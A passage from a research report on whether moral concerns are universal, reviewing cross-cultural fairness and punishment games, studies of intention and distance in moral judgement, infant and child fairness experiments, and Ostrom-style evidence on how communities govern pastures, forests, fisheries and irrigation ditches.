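The lists are good evidence that people in very different places admire generosity and helpfulness, since participants named these qualities without prompting. They are weaker evidence of consensus, because fewer than three in ten participants named any one of these items, and the pooled figures don't show whether an item was common at three sites and rare at the other five. One researcher coded all the answers. People at six of the eight sites follow Christianity, Hinduism or Buddhism, so some of the overlap may come from what missionaries and priests have taught.

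In a separate study of the Hadza, one of the two groups with no world religion, 94 people judged the character of others they lived with. They largely agreed on what good character is, but not on who had it. Perhaps the judges had seen the same person behave differently, since a man who shares meat generously with his brother-in-law may give little to the family in the next hut. If people judge character to choose whom to cooperate with, this disagreement limits how far a good reputation can spread, even when everyone wants the same qualities in a partner.

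## Experiments on fairness, punishment and intention across societies

The Hadza who judged one another's character could say what they liked without losing anything. Economists and anthropologists have also given people in small-scale societies real money to divide, and recorded how much they shared and how much they would pay to punish someone who didn't. Other researchers have told people short stories to learn whether they excuse accidents, or offered sweets to children and puppets to infants to find out how early moral concerns appear. Experimenters can control the situation much better than an ethnographer can, but they have less control over how participants interpret it.

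### Splitting ten units

In the ultimatum game, a proposer receives a sum of money, say ten units, and offers part of it to a responder. If the responder accepts, they split the money that way; if not, neither gets anything. The dictator game is the same except that the second player has to take whatever the first one gives. In the third-party punishment game, an observer with five units of her own watches a dictator game and may pay one unit to take three away from the dictator.

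Suppose the first player keeps eight units and gives two. The table shows what each person ends up with.

| Game | Who can respond | If they let it stand | If they object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | The second player | 8 and 2 | 0 and 0 |
| Dictator | Nobody | 8 and 2 | Not possible |
| Third-party punishment | An observer with 5 | 8 and 2, observer keeps 5 | 5 and 2, observer keeps 4 |

In the ultimatum game, people who cared only about their own money would accept any offer above zero, and a selfish proposer who expected this would offer a single unit. Selfish people would also give nothing in the dictator game and never pay to punish others.

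*"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports that students' most common offer in the ultimatum game is half, their average offer is 40% to 45%, and responders reject offers of 20% about half the time. In the dictator game, students most often give nothing, and the average gift is usually between 20% and 30%.

A proposer in the ultimatum game may make a generous offer only out of prudence. If half of responders reject two units out of ten, a proposer who offers two makes four on average, while one who offers five makes five, provided that nobody rejects an equal split. Responders who give up two units so that the proposer won't get eight are better evidence of a concern for fairness, as are dictators who give anything at all. The observer's choice is the closest to a moral judgement about other people, because her own share was never in dispute.

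### Offers in fifteen societies

Nearly all the early players were university students, so nobody could tell whether the results reflected human nature or student life. Henrich's team ran the games in 15 small-scale societies in 12 countries. Three of the groups were foragers, six were slash-and-burn gardeners, four were nomadic herders and two were small-scale farmers. Players did not know whom they were paired with, and they played for sums that were substantial by local standards.

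People did not behave as the selfish model predicts in any of the 15 societies. Behavior also varied much more across these societies than it does among students in different countries. In the project's first report, *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), average ultimatum offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% in Lamalera, a whale-hunting village in Indonesia.

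Rejections varied just as much. The Machiguenga accepted nearly all the low offers they received, and no Tsimane' responder in Bolivia rejected anything. Among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, many proposers offered more than half, and responders often rejected even these offers. Such rejections are hard to explain as protests against greed. The researchers think responders refused because accepting a gift in these societies puts a person in debt to the giver, who may call in the favour at an inconvenient time.

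The Au and Gnau case supports one of the project's general findings, that people often play the games the way they deal with one another in everyday life. Lamalera also fits, since nobody can catch a whale alone and the crews divide the carcass by strict rules. Machiguenga families do most things by themselves and have little practice in sharing with anyone else.

Prinz required a universal to rule something out. Among these 15 societies, the game results rule out one in which hardly anyone gives or refuses anything against their own interest. They also count against a universal rule of equal division. Models such as Skyrms's show why equal shares can spread, but in the Amazon they evidently had not spread to dealings between anonymous villagers.

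### Markets, religion and third-party punishment

Players were more generous and cooperative in societies where people bought and sold more in markets, and where they gained more in daily life from working with others. These two features predicted much of the difference between groups. A player's age, sex, education or wealth did not consistently predict how they played, which suggests that players were following local norms.

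The first round covered only fifteen societies, which is few for testing two explanations at once, and the field researchers ranked the societies on both features by their own judgement. In a later round, they measured market integration as the share of its calories that a household buys. In *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010), Henrich and colleagues reported that the link between markets and fair offers held with this better measure. Members of a world religion, such as Christianity or Islam, also made fairer offers, though not in every game.

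These are correlations. People who trade with strangers may develop norms for treating strangers fairly, but societies with such norms may also find it easier to trade. Missionaries often bring schools and medicine, and shops tend to open in the same places, so the effect of religion is hard to separate from the effects of these other changes. In *Moralistic gods, supernatural punishment and the expansion of human sociality* (2016), Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues found that people in eight communities gave more money to distant strangers of the same religion if they thought their god knew more about wrongdoing and punished it more. This fairness may not extend to people of other religions.

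Henrich and colleagues studied punishment in 15 populations for *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (2006). In every population, some people paid to punish, and they did so more often as the split became less equal. The number willing to pay varied greatly between populations. People also gave more in societies where they punished more. In the 2010 study, people punished more in larger communities, perhaps because gossip and the threat of losing help are enough in small ones.

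Members of small communities who had few dealings in markets made less generous offers to an anonymous partner, even though they live among people who remember what they did. This complicates the idea that sociality explains fairness. Fairness towards people one cannot identify seems, at best, to be universal only under certain conditions, and regular dealings with strangers may be one of them.

### What players take the game to be

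In ordinary life, people rarely receive money from a foreigner to divide with a neighbour who will never find out who they are, so players may interpret the games by comparing them to something familiar. In one game, players pay into a common fund that the experimenter increases and shares out. Orma herders in Kenya recognised this as *harambee*, a Kenyan custom in which villagers contribute to a project such as a school. The experimenters were therefore measuring how the Orma behave at a harambee, which is useful but different from what they were measuring in Peru.

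The social scientist Dan Sperber makes a general version of this complaint in the comments to Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment* (2016). He considers the 15-society project among the best of its kind, but thinks that without more ethnography such experiments produce precise answers to poorly defined questions. He is right that a 40% offer can mean different things in different places. But his objection assumes that players bring local norms to the games, so the games probably still reveal something about those norms.

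Two other objections to these experiments, that the stakes are too low and that the players lack experience, are weaker. Henrich and colleagues report that raising the stakes in the ultimatum game to as much as three months' income hardly changes how people play, and that people who play repeatedly often don't change their behaviour in any systematic way.

A more serious problem is that players know someone is studying them. In *Natural-field dictator game shows no altruistic giving* (2013), Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer gave casino chips to people waiting at bus stops in Las Vegas, near a stranger they could have shared with. Nobody who was unaware of the experiment shared any chips, while people who knew about it gave roughly what dictators usually give. Dictators' gifts may therefore partly measure the wish to look decent to an experimenter. The finding casts less doubt on rejections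 in the ultimatum game, because an offended responder has an obvious reason to reject.

### Accidents and intentions in ten societies

People who condemn the same act may still disagree about when to blame the person who did it. The distinction between breaking a neighbour's window on purpose and by accident is so basic in Western law and philosophy that psychologists have generally assumed everyone makes it. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested this assumption with 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies, including the Hadza, Himba herders in Namibia, the Martu of Australia and villagers on Yasawa in Fiji. The other two, Los Angeles and the Ukrainian village of Storozhnitsa, were Western.

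Participants heard stories about someone who hit a person, poisoned a village well, took another person's bag or ate a forbidden food. In one version the act was deliberate, and in another it was an accident. For example, the person who took the bag might have mistaken it for his own. Two other versions didn't mention intention but gave the person either a motive for the act or a reason to avoid it. Each participant heard one story in each version. They used five-point scales to rate how bad the act was, whether the person deserved punishment or reward, and what others would think of him.

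The deliberate and accidental versions differed by about as much as the versions with and without a motive, so the researchers grouped them as either high intent or low intent. Across all ten societies, high intent multiplied the odds of a harsher judgement by five. For example, if people had a 50% chance of calling the accident "bad" or worse (odds of one to one), they would have an 83% chance of judging the deliberate act that way (odds of five to one).

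The effect depended heavily on the story. Intention multiplied the odds by 20 for theft and by 7 for poisoning, but only by 1.5 for eating forbidden food, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

The effect of intention also depended on the society. It was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, while among the Himba and on Yasawa intention made no significant overall difference. The Hadza also gave intention little or no weight in the stories about theft and poisoning. Societies differed most in how much intention mattered for theft. This surprised the researchers, who had reason to expect the most variation over food taboos, where intention matters less even in the West.

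"Fundamental variation" is nevertheless a strong phrase for the overall pattern. In the study's main statistical model, the average effect of intention was much larger than the variation in that effect between societies. Even in a society one standard deviation below the average, intention would multiply the odds of a harsher judgment by about three. There were some striking exceptions in individual cases, but people usually judged deliberate wrongs more harshly.

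A second set of stories concerned excuses for hitting someone. In almost every society, people largely excused a man who struck an attacker, or who struck someone blocking his way to the bucket he needed to put out a fire. Insanity and honest mistakes were good excuses in the two Western societies but made no difference on Yasawa. No society judged the offender less harshly for sincerely believing that hitting weak people was good for them.

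Barrett and colleagues conclude that their results contradict the strong hypothesis that people everywhere take reasons into account in most moral judgements, especially about harm, but support the weaker one that reasons play some part in moral judgement in every society. In terms of Prinz's formula, "Don't harm x, unless P", the researchers compared what different societies put in the place of P. Self-defence and necessity recurred, so the excuses did not vary at random and the universal rule has more content than Prinz feared.

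### The dispute over the vignettes

Sperber objected that the researchers never discussed what "moral" means or whether the local words for "bad person" and "punish" were close enough in meaning for numerical comparison. Yasawans had rated all four offences about equally mildly, whether or not the act was deliberate. Sperber thought it more likely that they had decided the proper response was to keep pointing to the middle of the scale.

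He also noted that the theft in the story took place between strangers, while nearly all Yasawans know one another. Earlier fieldwork on the island had found that villagers considered it more acceptable to steal from expensive resorts than from people they knew. A Yasawan may not see taking a stranger's bag as much of an offence, so a lack of intent would have little to excuse. He would have preferred anthropologists in each society to first find out which harms people there judge differently when they are accidental, and then design the experiments.

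Clark Barrett replied that a study can collect comparable data from many places or explain one place in depth, and that his team had chosen to compare many places. He considered it a virtue that they had not invented a story to explain each society's results. As evidence that people were making moral judgements, he pointed out that ratings of badness, punishment and reputation rose and fell together. Ratings of badness alone would be weaker evidence, because we might call a piece of tuna bad without thinking it should be punished.

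That answers one objection well, because it shows that participants were judging the offender. It does not show that people in different societies were judging the same offence. Barrett accepted that "some, much, or all" of the variation might come from how people interpreted the stories. Another commentator, Thom Scott-Phillips, asked how this fitted with the abstract's confident claim that moral judgements themselves vary.

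The study's data weaken one of Sperber's suggestions. Yasawans judged violence in self-defence or out of necessity much more leniently than other violence, so they used different parts of the scale when they saw a reason to.

Rita McNamara and colleagues, in *Weighing outcome vs. intent across societies* (2019), started from the ethnographic observation that Yasawans avoid speculating about what others are thinking. Yasawan participants judged accidents more harshly than failed attempts to do harm. But after a task that made them think about people's thoughts, they judged the failed attempts more harshly. Yasawans evidently understand intentions, but local manners discourage them from using that understanding.

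Something similar may be true in Madagascar, where people expect incest to bring disaster even if the couple didn't know they were related. The punishment can fall on innocent people, and the whole community has to repair the damage. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) argues that people there still understand the role of intention, but treat the question of who is to blame separately from the more frightening question of what happens to society. An experimenter who asked only about the consequences might easily conclude that they ignore intention.

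### Wrongs far away and long ago

Some of the same researchers also asked whether people think a wrong is equally wrong everywhere. The psychologist Elliot Turiel had argued that this belief distinguishes moral rules from conventions. In his view, people think that hitting an innocent person is wrong in any country, whatever the authorities say, but that a school's dress code applies only to its pupils and only while the school keeps it.

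Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, instead predicted that people would condemn distant wrongs less severely and soften their judgement when a local authority approved of the act. They reasoned that condemning people takes time and makes enemies, while the benefits, such as deterring offenders and impressing potential partners, come mostly from condemning wrongs close to home.

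Researchers read seven stories to 237 adults in five small-scale societies, in Storozhnitsa and in urban California. The offences included stealing a stranger's money, beating a wife without provocation, bribing a witness and rape. Participants rated each act, then rated it again as if an important local person had said it was "not bad", then as if it had happened long ago, and finally as if it had happened far away in another society.

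In all seven societies, people judged acts less severely when the acts were distant in time or place, but distance did not make wrong acts acceptable in any of them. An authority's approval had a significant effect in four societies, and the effect was in the same direction in the other three. Ukrainian villagers softened their judgements the most and Yasawans the least. Californians were in the middle, which may surprise people who associate universal human rights with Western liberals.

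The size of these reductions is uncertain, because the researchers analysed only acts that participants had first rated "bad" or "extremely bad". Someone who starts at the end of the scale can only become more lenient, so even careless answers to the later questions would make judgements seem more lenient on average. Participants also heard the three variations in the same order every time, and may have assumed that someone who keeps asking the same question expects a different answer.

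Participants may instead have been reporting what people in the distant place would think. Fessler and colleagues reply that this would have softened judgments of all seven stories equally, but some changed much more than others. This is unconvincing, because participants could easily believe that people in the past tolerated wife-beating but not theft. They argue more convincingly that people often imagine morals used to be stricter, which would have made old offences seem worse.

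If the finding is right, it fits the ethnographic cases of people who were proud of robbing an enemy or a neighbouring village. A concern can therefore exist in every society even if people don't apply it to everyone.

### Children who refuse sweets

If people are born ready to care about fairness, children in different societies should start to show it at similar ages. Peter Blake and colleagues tested this in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies* (2015), with 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. One child in each pair decided whether to accept a division of sweets. If that child refused, neither child got any.

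In some rounds the deciding child would get one sweet and the other child four. A child who refused gave up one sweet to stop the other from getting more, which psychologists call disadvantageous inequity aversion. In other rounds the numbers were reversed, so a child who refused gave up four sweets to avoid getting more than the other child, which is called advantageous inequity aversion.

By middle childhood, children in all seven societies refused to get less than their partner. Children in only three, Canada, the United States and Uganda, also came to refuse getting more than their partner, and they did so at a later age.

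A child who rejects one sweet when another child would get four may be objecting to unfairness, but she could also be envious or hate losing. A child who turns down four sweets when the other would get one has no such motive, and is applying to herself a rule that she might be expected to apply only to others. This second kind of refusal is much closer to a moral concern with fairness, and it is the kind that varied between societies. It is hardly generous, though, because it also leaves the other child without a sweet.

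By the age of ten, children in all seven groups resented getting less. This reaction could be innate, but children could also learn it, since everywhere they grow up competing with siblings and playmates for things they want. The finding is consistent with both explanations, which is one reason psychologists have studied infants.

### Helpers and hinderers

In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden shape with eyes as it tried to climb a hill. One character, the helper, pushed it up, and another, the hinderer, pushed it down. When the infants could reach for one of the two, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper. Infants also preferred the helper to a neutral character, and a neutral character to the hinderer. According to *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012), the team concluded that the ability to evaluate others by their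 social behaviour is innate.

That critique proposed a simpler explanation. In the original show, the climber bounced when it reached the top, so infants might have liked the helper because it appeared with an entertaining bounce. When the critics made the climber bounce at the bottom instead, infants preferred the hinderer. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied that infants' choices depended on whether the climber looked towards its goal. The critics' climber may not have seemed to have a goal, so infants may not have seen the helper as helping it.

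Other laboratories had trouble reproducing the basic result. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues, 2015) reports two failed attempts to replicate a version with a puppet opening a box, in which 75% of nine-month-olds had originally chosen the helper. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020), 16 of 32 infants chose the helper, the number expected by chance, even though Hamlin had given the researchers detailed advice.

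The largest test came from ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant study together. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) used the hill scenario in 37 laboratories on five continents. The researchers tested 1,018 infants between five and a half and ten and a half months old, and had usable data from 567. About 49% chose the helper. In a comparison condition, the characters pushed an object without eyes, and 56% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50%.

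Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, still consider the overall preference robust. They cite meta-analyses, which combine many studies, including failed ones. But one of these dates from 2018, before the large replication. Meta-analyses can also include only studies that researchers have made available, and laboratories that find no effect are less likely to publish. The ManyBabies laboratories committed in advance to reporting whatever they found, so their result on the hill scenario deserves more weight.

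Woo and colleagues also ran new experiments online with 141 eleven-month-olds. In a preregistered study, the infants looked longer at a puppet that returned a lost ball than at one that took it away. The preference became doubtful when a puppet behaved differently once in five shows, and it disappeared when the odd act came first. Real people are rarely so consistent, so if infants do evaluate others, the ability would not yet be much use for choosing whom to trust.

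Moral foundations theorists count early signs in infants as evidence that a foundation is innate. The helper studies were once among the best evidence of this kind, but they now provide weak support at most, so the claim that concern for others is inborn needs better evidence. The concern could still be innate, because innate traits can appear late, as adult teeth do, and infants may recognise helping in ways that reaching for a puppet does not reveal.

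### Stated values and conduct

In every population in the 2006 study, some people gave up real money, either as responders refusing a small share or as observers paying to punish a stranger. This rules out the view that people only profess to care about fairness.

The experiments also show that people do not always do what they say they should. In *I Should but I Won't* (2013), Craig Smith, Peter Blake and Paul Harris asked American children between three and eight how stickers should be shared. Even the youngest said that they and others should share equally, but children mostly kept more for themselves until they were seven or eight.

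For adults too, behaviour in games is an imperfect guide to conduct outside them. In *Collective Action in Action* (2008), Michael Gurven and Jeffrey Winking compared Tsimane' villagers' choices in games with their behaviour at home. People who were generous in the games did not consistently share more food or do more for the community. Games may therefore be better evidence of a society's norms than of any one person's character, which would also explain why individual traits predicted so little in the 15 societies.

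People who answered the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire rated proportionality, or reward according to merit, above equality, yet equal splits are common in the ultimatum game. These findings may not conflict. The players had done nothing to earn the money, so someone who believes in rewarding work has no reason to prefer an unequal split. Testing proportionality against equality requires a game in which one player has done more of the work.

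In the free-list study, which included the Hadza among its eight groups, generosity was the most salient quality of a good person. But in the first round of games, the Hadza made low offers and rejected many of them. Frank Marlowe, who ran the games there, knew from his fieldwork that the Hadza share a lot of food, but often reluctantly, and that a hunter who can hide his meat sometimes does. In camp, other people see the meat and demand some. Players in the anonymous game faced no such demands and could keep more for themselves.

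## How communities govern shared resources

When Hadza demand meat from a successful hunter, they settle who may use something that everyone in camp wants. Villages that share a pasture, forest or irrigation canal have to settle the same question every year. Their rules are useful evidence about moral concerns because the people who make them often have to live with the results. Until the 1980s, many scholars assumed that villagers could not govern a shared resource by themselves.

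### Hardin's pasture

The assumption draws heavily on *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), in which the biologist Garrett Hardin asked readers to picture "a pasture open to all". Suppose ten herders use the pasture and one considers adding a cow. The cow will earn him 100, but the extra grazing will cost the ten herders 150 in total. His share of that loss is only 15, so he gains 85. The other nine lose 135 between them, leaving the group 50 worse off. Every herder has the same incentive, so they all keep adding cows until the grass is gone.

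(Hardin himself put the gain at nearly +1 and the herder's share of the damage at a fraction of −1. Taken literally, the group then roughly breaks even. The tragedy begins only when the pasture is so crowded that another cow does more damage than it is worth.)

The argument is sound for open access, where anyone may add animals and nobody can stop them. But a pasture that a village owns in common need not be open to all. If the village fines a herder 100 for adding an extra cow, he loses 15 overall, so by the same reasoning he should not add it.

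Hardin recommended either private property or "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". A village with grazing rules fits the second description fairly well, but his examples of coercion were measures like taxes and parking meters, and many scholars and officials concluded that a government would have to step in. He didn't expect the remedy to be fair, because he thought "Injustice is preferable to total ruin." He considered inheritance unjust, for example, but thought people put up with it because they had nothing better.

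### Ostrom's design principles

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying communities that had avoided the tragedy of the commons. In her Nobel lecture, *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems* (2010), she describes how her team screened more than 500 case studies to find usable information on 44 groups of inshore fishers and 47 irrigation systems. Of the fishing groups, 33 had informal rules about who could fish where and how much they could catch, and the other 11 had no organisation. Of the 25 irrigation systems that farmers ran themselves, 18 performed well. In Nepal, farmer-run systems typically produced more rice, distributed water more equitably and had better-maintained canals than government-run ones.

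Ostrom also argued that scholars had missed villagers' property because they looked only for the right to sell it. She and Edella Schlager divided ownership into five rights: to enter a place, to harvest from it, to manage it, to keep others out, and to sell or lease any of these rights. A villager may have the first four without the fifth. A society can therefore care a great deal about trespass and theft even if little of its land can be sold.

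Ostrom's team found 27 kinds of rule about who could use a resource and 112 about what users could take. She had hoped to learn which rules led to success, but the successful ones varied so much from place to place that she gave up. She looked instead for more general features that long-lived institutions shared and failed ones lacked, and in 1990 she published a list of eight "design principles".

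*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) checked the list against 77 cases from later studies and split three of the principles in two. The table shows how many of the successful and failed cases satisfied each principle. The totals differ because many case studies lacked clear information on some of them.

| Design principle | Successes that had it | Failures that had it |
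|---|---|---|
| 1A. It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| 1B. It is clear where the resource begins and ends | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| 2A. The rules suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| 2B. Users benefit in proportion to what they contribute | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Most users can take part in changing the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| 4A. Monitors check the users and the resource | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
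| 4B. The monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| 5. Penalties rise with the seriousness or context of the offence | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| 6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| 7. The government lets users make their own rules | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| 8. Local bodies belong to larger ones | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

Every principle was more common among the successful communities. The difference was largest for proportional benefits and accountable monitors, although few failed cases had information on either. The principles do not guarantee success, since 13 of 20 failed communities had a government that let them make their own rules.

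Cox and his co-authors worked at Ostrom's university, and she commented on their manuscript. They tried to limit bias by following each case author's judgement over their own. Researchers who study a thriving fishery could still describe its boundaries as clear because it is thriving. However, the 31 studies that never mentioned the principles supported them at least as well as the 60 that did, so researchers were probably not just finding what Ostrom had told them to look for.

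The bigger difficulty is telling cause from effect. In one study of 95 Indian forests, villages with a guard had forests in worse condition, apparently because people hire guards when a forest is already in trouble. Meetings could also go with healthier forests without causing them, if villagers who trust one another find it easy both to hold meetings and to leave trees standing. Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor argued that the basic feature of Ostrom's successful cases was a "community of mutually vulnerable actors", who could then create the rules. Such a community is close to what this report means by sociality.

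Some evidence fits their view. Cox and colleagues cite a study of 48 irrigation communities in south India, where farmers with closer ties to towns or markets generally cooperated less. People who can earn a living elsewhere depend less on the canal and on each other. In the economic games, by contrast, people from societies with more market trade made fairer offers to anonymous partners. Markets may therefore strengthen fairness to strangers while weakening arrangements between neighbours.

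### Sharing a ditch

Farmers in the Taos Valley of New Mexico share irrigation ditches called acequias. Water rights come with land. In a good year, each member gets water and owes work on the ditch in proportion to the land he owns. In a dry year, the members change the rule so that everyone gets enough to survive.

Suppose three farmers own six hectares, three hectares and one hectare, and share a ditch that carries 100 units of water. If they divide it in proportion to their land, they get 60, 30 and 10 units. In a drought the ditch carries only 35 units, and the same rule would give them 21, 10.5 and 3.5. If a household needs at least 8 units, the farmer with the least land gets 8, and the other two might divide the remaining 27 in the old proportion, taking 18 and 9. The farmer with the most land still gets the most water, but he also gives up the most to meet that need.

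The anthropologist David Guillet described a similar change of rule in Peru, where the proportional shares go back to the Inka. Spain ruled both regions, so they may not be independent cases. The farmers divide proportionally when there is enough for everyone and put basic needs first when there isn't, whereas the questionnaire items on proportionality don't take the amount available into account.

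Farmers in the Peruvian village of Huaynacotas and on the acequias can easily monitor each other's water use. They water one section of land completely before the water moves on to the next, so everyone knows whose turn it is, and the neighbours waiting for theirs have good reason to watch. The people of the acequias have long taken disputes between communities to court, and some of their present agreements rest on rulings more than a century old.

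Forests are harder to watch, so communities often pay guards. Ambika Gautam and Ganesh Shivakoti compared two forests in the hills of Nepal. At Jylachitti, the users hired two guards, paid them from household contributions and supervised their work. At Dhulikhel, the local authorities paid the guards and the users had no such control. By the end of the study, people were taking too much timber from Dhulikhel. The municipality had also banned users from collecting leaf litter and fallen twigs, which custom had always allowed, and few obeyed the ban.

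Penalties need to be enforced to be effective. Three communities in the Indian state of Maharashtra had graduated penalties for misusing their forests, but only one enforced them strictly, and it was the only one that managed its forest successfully.

### Talking and fining in the laboratory

Field studies can't easily separate the effects of talk, penalties and trust. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested talk and penalties separately and together in a laboratory. Eight players each divided tokens between a market with a fixed return and a commons whose return per token fell as the group put more in.

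The group did best with 36 tokens in the commons, but game theory predicted that selfish players would put in 8 each, or 64 in total. Because the payoffs were quadratic, these figures imply that a player with x tokens in the commons, when the group has X, gains in proportion to

x(72 − X)

compared with leaving them in the other market. At the best total of 36, the group gains 36 × 36 = 1,296. Suppose a player who has put in 4 of those tokens raises his amount to 10. His own gain rises from 4 × 36 = 144 to 10 × 30 = 300, while the other seven together drop from 1,152 to 960. This is the herder's extra cow again. When all eight have put in 8 tokens, nobody can do better by changing alone, and the group gains only 64 × 8 = 512, about 40% of the best result.

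Players who could not communicate did even worse than that. When they could meet and talk between rounds, they usually agreed on a limit and often kept to it, and their earnings rose substantially. Nobody could enforce a promise or even see who had broken one, but the players still scolded the unknown cheats. Game theorists call such unenforceable communication "cheap talk" and would expect selfish players to ignore it.

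Players who could pay to fine each other, but had not agreed on any rules, used fines so freely that the cost outweighed the benefit. Some of the fines looked like revenge on people who had behaved well. Groups that talked and then chose to adopt a system of fines did best, earning 90% of the maximum even after paying for the fines. Because these groups chose the system themselves, they may have been more cooperative from the start.

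Juan-Camilo Cardenas and colleagues ran a similar game in ten Colombian villages whose people depended on local resources. In five villages, the players could talk. In the other five, they faced an official limit on time in the forest, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection each round. Players under the official limit took more from the forest than players who could talk.

Ostrom cites this as evidence that outside rules can crowd out voluntary cooperation. That may be right, but the rule was weak. At those odds, it would deter a selfish person only if the penalty were more than sixteen times the gain from cheating. The experimenters also kept penalties secret from the other players, so offenders had no reason to feel ashamed. A better test would give the outside rule the same publicity as the villagers' own agreement.

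### Why hunters share their meat

Forager camps share large game without anything as formal as a ditch association. Anthropologists have several explanations, which predict different moral concerns.

The most familiar explanation for meat sharing is insurance. If each of six hunters has a 5% chance of a kill on any day, a man who keeps his own meat has about a 21% chance of getting none in a month. If all six share, his chance of getting none falls to about 1 in 10,000. On this account, meat sharing is a form of reciprocity, and we would expect people to condemn those who take meat without giving any back.

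However, *Hadza meat sharing* (2001) reports that Hadza practice did not fit this pattern. Among the Meriam of the Torres Strait, Bliege Bird (2002) found that over 80% of sharing relationships between households ran one way. This seems to count against the idea that sharing works as insurance, but such studies usually last weeks or months, and a family could repay meat years later or with childcare.

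A second explanation is tolerated theft. A hunter who has eaten his fill gains little from the rest of the carcass, and hungry people gain a lot, so they will press harder for it than he will to keep it. This needs no moral concern at all. It also doesn't explain why men hunt animals that they know they will lose. In the 1980s, Hawkes, O'Connell and Blurton Jones (2014), in *More Lessons from the Hadza about Men's Work*, saw Hadza men pursue big game almost exclusively, although they rarely succeeded, most of the meat went to others and their own families would have eaten better if they had done something else. (Other researchers believe that a hunter's family does get a larger share.)

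Men may hunt big game to signal how skilled or generous they are. Another possibility is that demands for meat have moral force, because people in camp think a man with meat ought to share it.

In *Why Hunt?*, Stibbard-Hawkes, Smith and Apicella (2022) asked 110 Hadza why they share food outside their households. When answering in their own words, people most often said something like "I have a good heart". When they picked their top three from seven suggested motives, 73% included reciprocity, 55% the risk that food would rot, and 50% a wish to look generous. Only 30% included complaints and 28% requests. But almost everyone said yes to every motive when asked about each in turn, so the answers show which reasons people prefer to give but rule out few of the motives.

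An experiment suggests that demands matter more than the interviews imply. In *Self-interest, not spontaneous generosity, drives equality among Hadza hunter-gatherers*, Dolan (2026) reports that 117 Hadza adults could privately give food tokens to an anonymous campmate or take some away. When they started with eight tokens and the campmate had four, 41% gave some away and 30% took more. When they started with four and the campmate had eight, 59% took some. The results came close to equality mostly when the person with less took tokens.

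The interviews asked people why they give, and the game measured what they take, so both results could be right. But taking is not the same as making a moral claim. The most common choice overall was to leave the campmate with nothing, so much of the taking was probably self-interest. Ethnographers often hear foragers complain that someone is stingy, which is better evidence of a moral demand because a person who relied on force alone would not need to make that accusation. The evidence would be stronger still if the same accusation came from people who were getting no meat either way.

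These explanations are compatible. A young man may hunt a giraffe to impress people, share the meat because they insist, and benefit when they share theirs the following month.

### What recurs and who loses

Successful communities mostly have ways to decide who may use a resource, divide it, monitor users and deal with those who take too much. This pattern appears in fisheries, forests and irrigation ditches on several continents. It rules out cases where people use a scarce resource for generations while anyone may take as much as they like. It does not require strict borders, since herders in the African Sahel negotiate access to overlapping grazing areas as needed. Formal penalties may not be essential either. Frances Cleaver found that people in the Nkayi district of Zimbabwe preferred to spend time negotiating agreement over water.

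The actual rights vary far more. Communities admit users by residence, membership or personal attributes, and divide the resource by landholding, past use or lottery. Some people always lose under these rules. A landless labourer on an acequia gets no irrigation water, however fairly the owners share it. On Chilika Lake in India, people from outside the traditional fishing communities began to compete for the catch in the 1990s, and four people were shot in the conflict in 1999. Several critics add that a village assembly may be formally open to everyone but run by a few powerful families.

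Cox and colleagues could easily have missed people who lose out in this way, because they counted a case as a success if the resource was well managed over the long term. A village could satisfy nearly all the principles and still keep its poorest families out of the forest. Hardin, at least, acknowledged that a rule could save the pasture and still be unjust.

Sharing a resource does not reliably lead people to make rules, either. A quarter of the fishing groups had no organisation, and the failed communities presumably needed rules as much as the successful ones did. If most communities without rules ruin their resource, nearly all the surviving communities will have rules, even if needing rules rarely leads people to create them. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that communities which sustain a scarce resource tend to have these kinds of rules.

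### Regulations and moral rules

Many of these rules are merely regulations. If an acequia moved a farmer's turn from Tuesday to Wednesday, nobody would think it wrong in itself to irrigate on a Wednesday, but taking water during a neighbour's turn would still be wrong. The timetable is a convention, like the possession rules that prevent fights, but it determines what counts as stealing.

One sign of a moral rule is that people treat the penalty for breaking it as more than a price. A parking meter charges only a price, and a driver who pays it has done nothing wrong. Ostrom's graduated penalties start very low, and if the first fine for an extra cow were only 5, Hardin's herder would pay it to gain 85. If small first fines work, offenders must either fear the larger ones to come or care that their neighbours have noticed. The laboratory players who scolded one another also seem to have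 thought that breaking a promise was wrong, even though they had no way to penalize anyone for it.

The ban on collecting fallen twigs at Dhulikhel had no moral support. Villagers had always gathered them for firewood, and an official's order to stop gave them no reason to feel like thieves.

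## Disputed cases: purity, sex and harm

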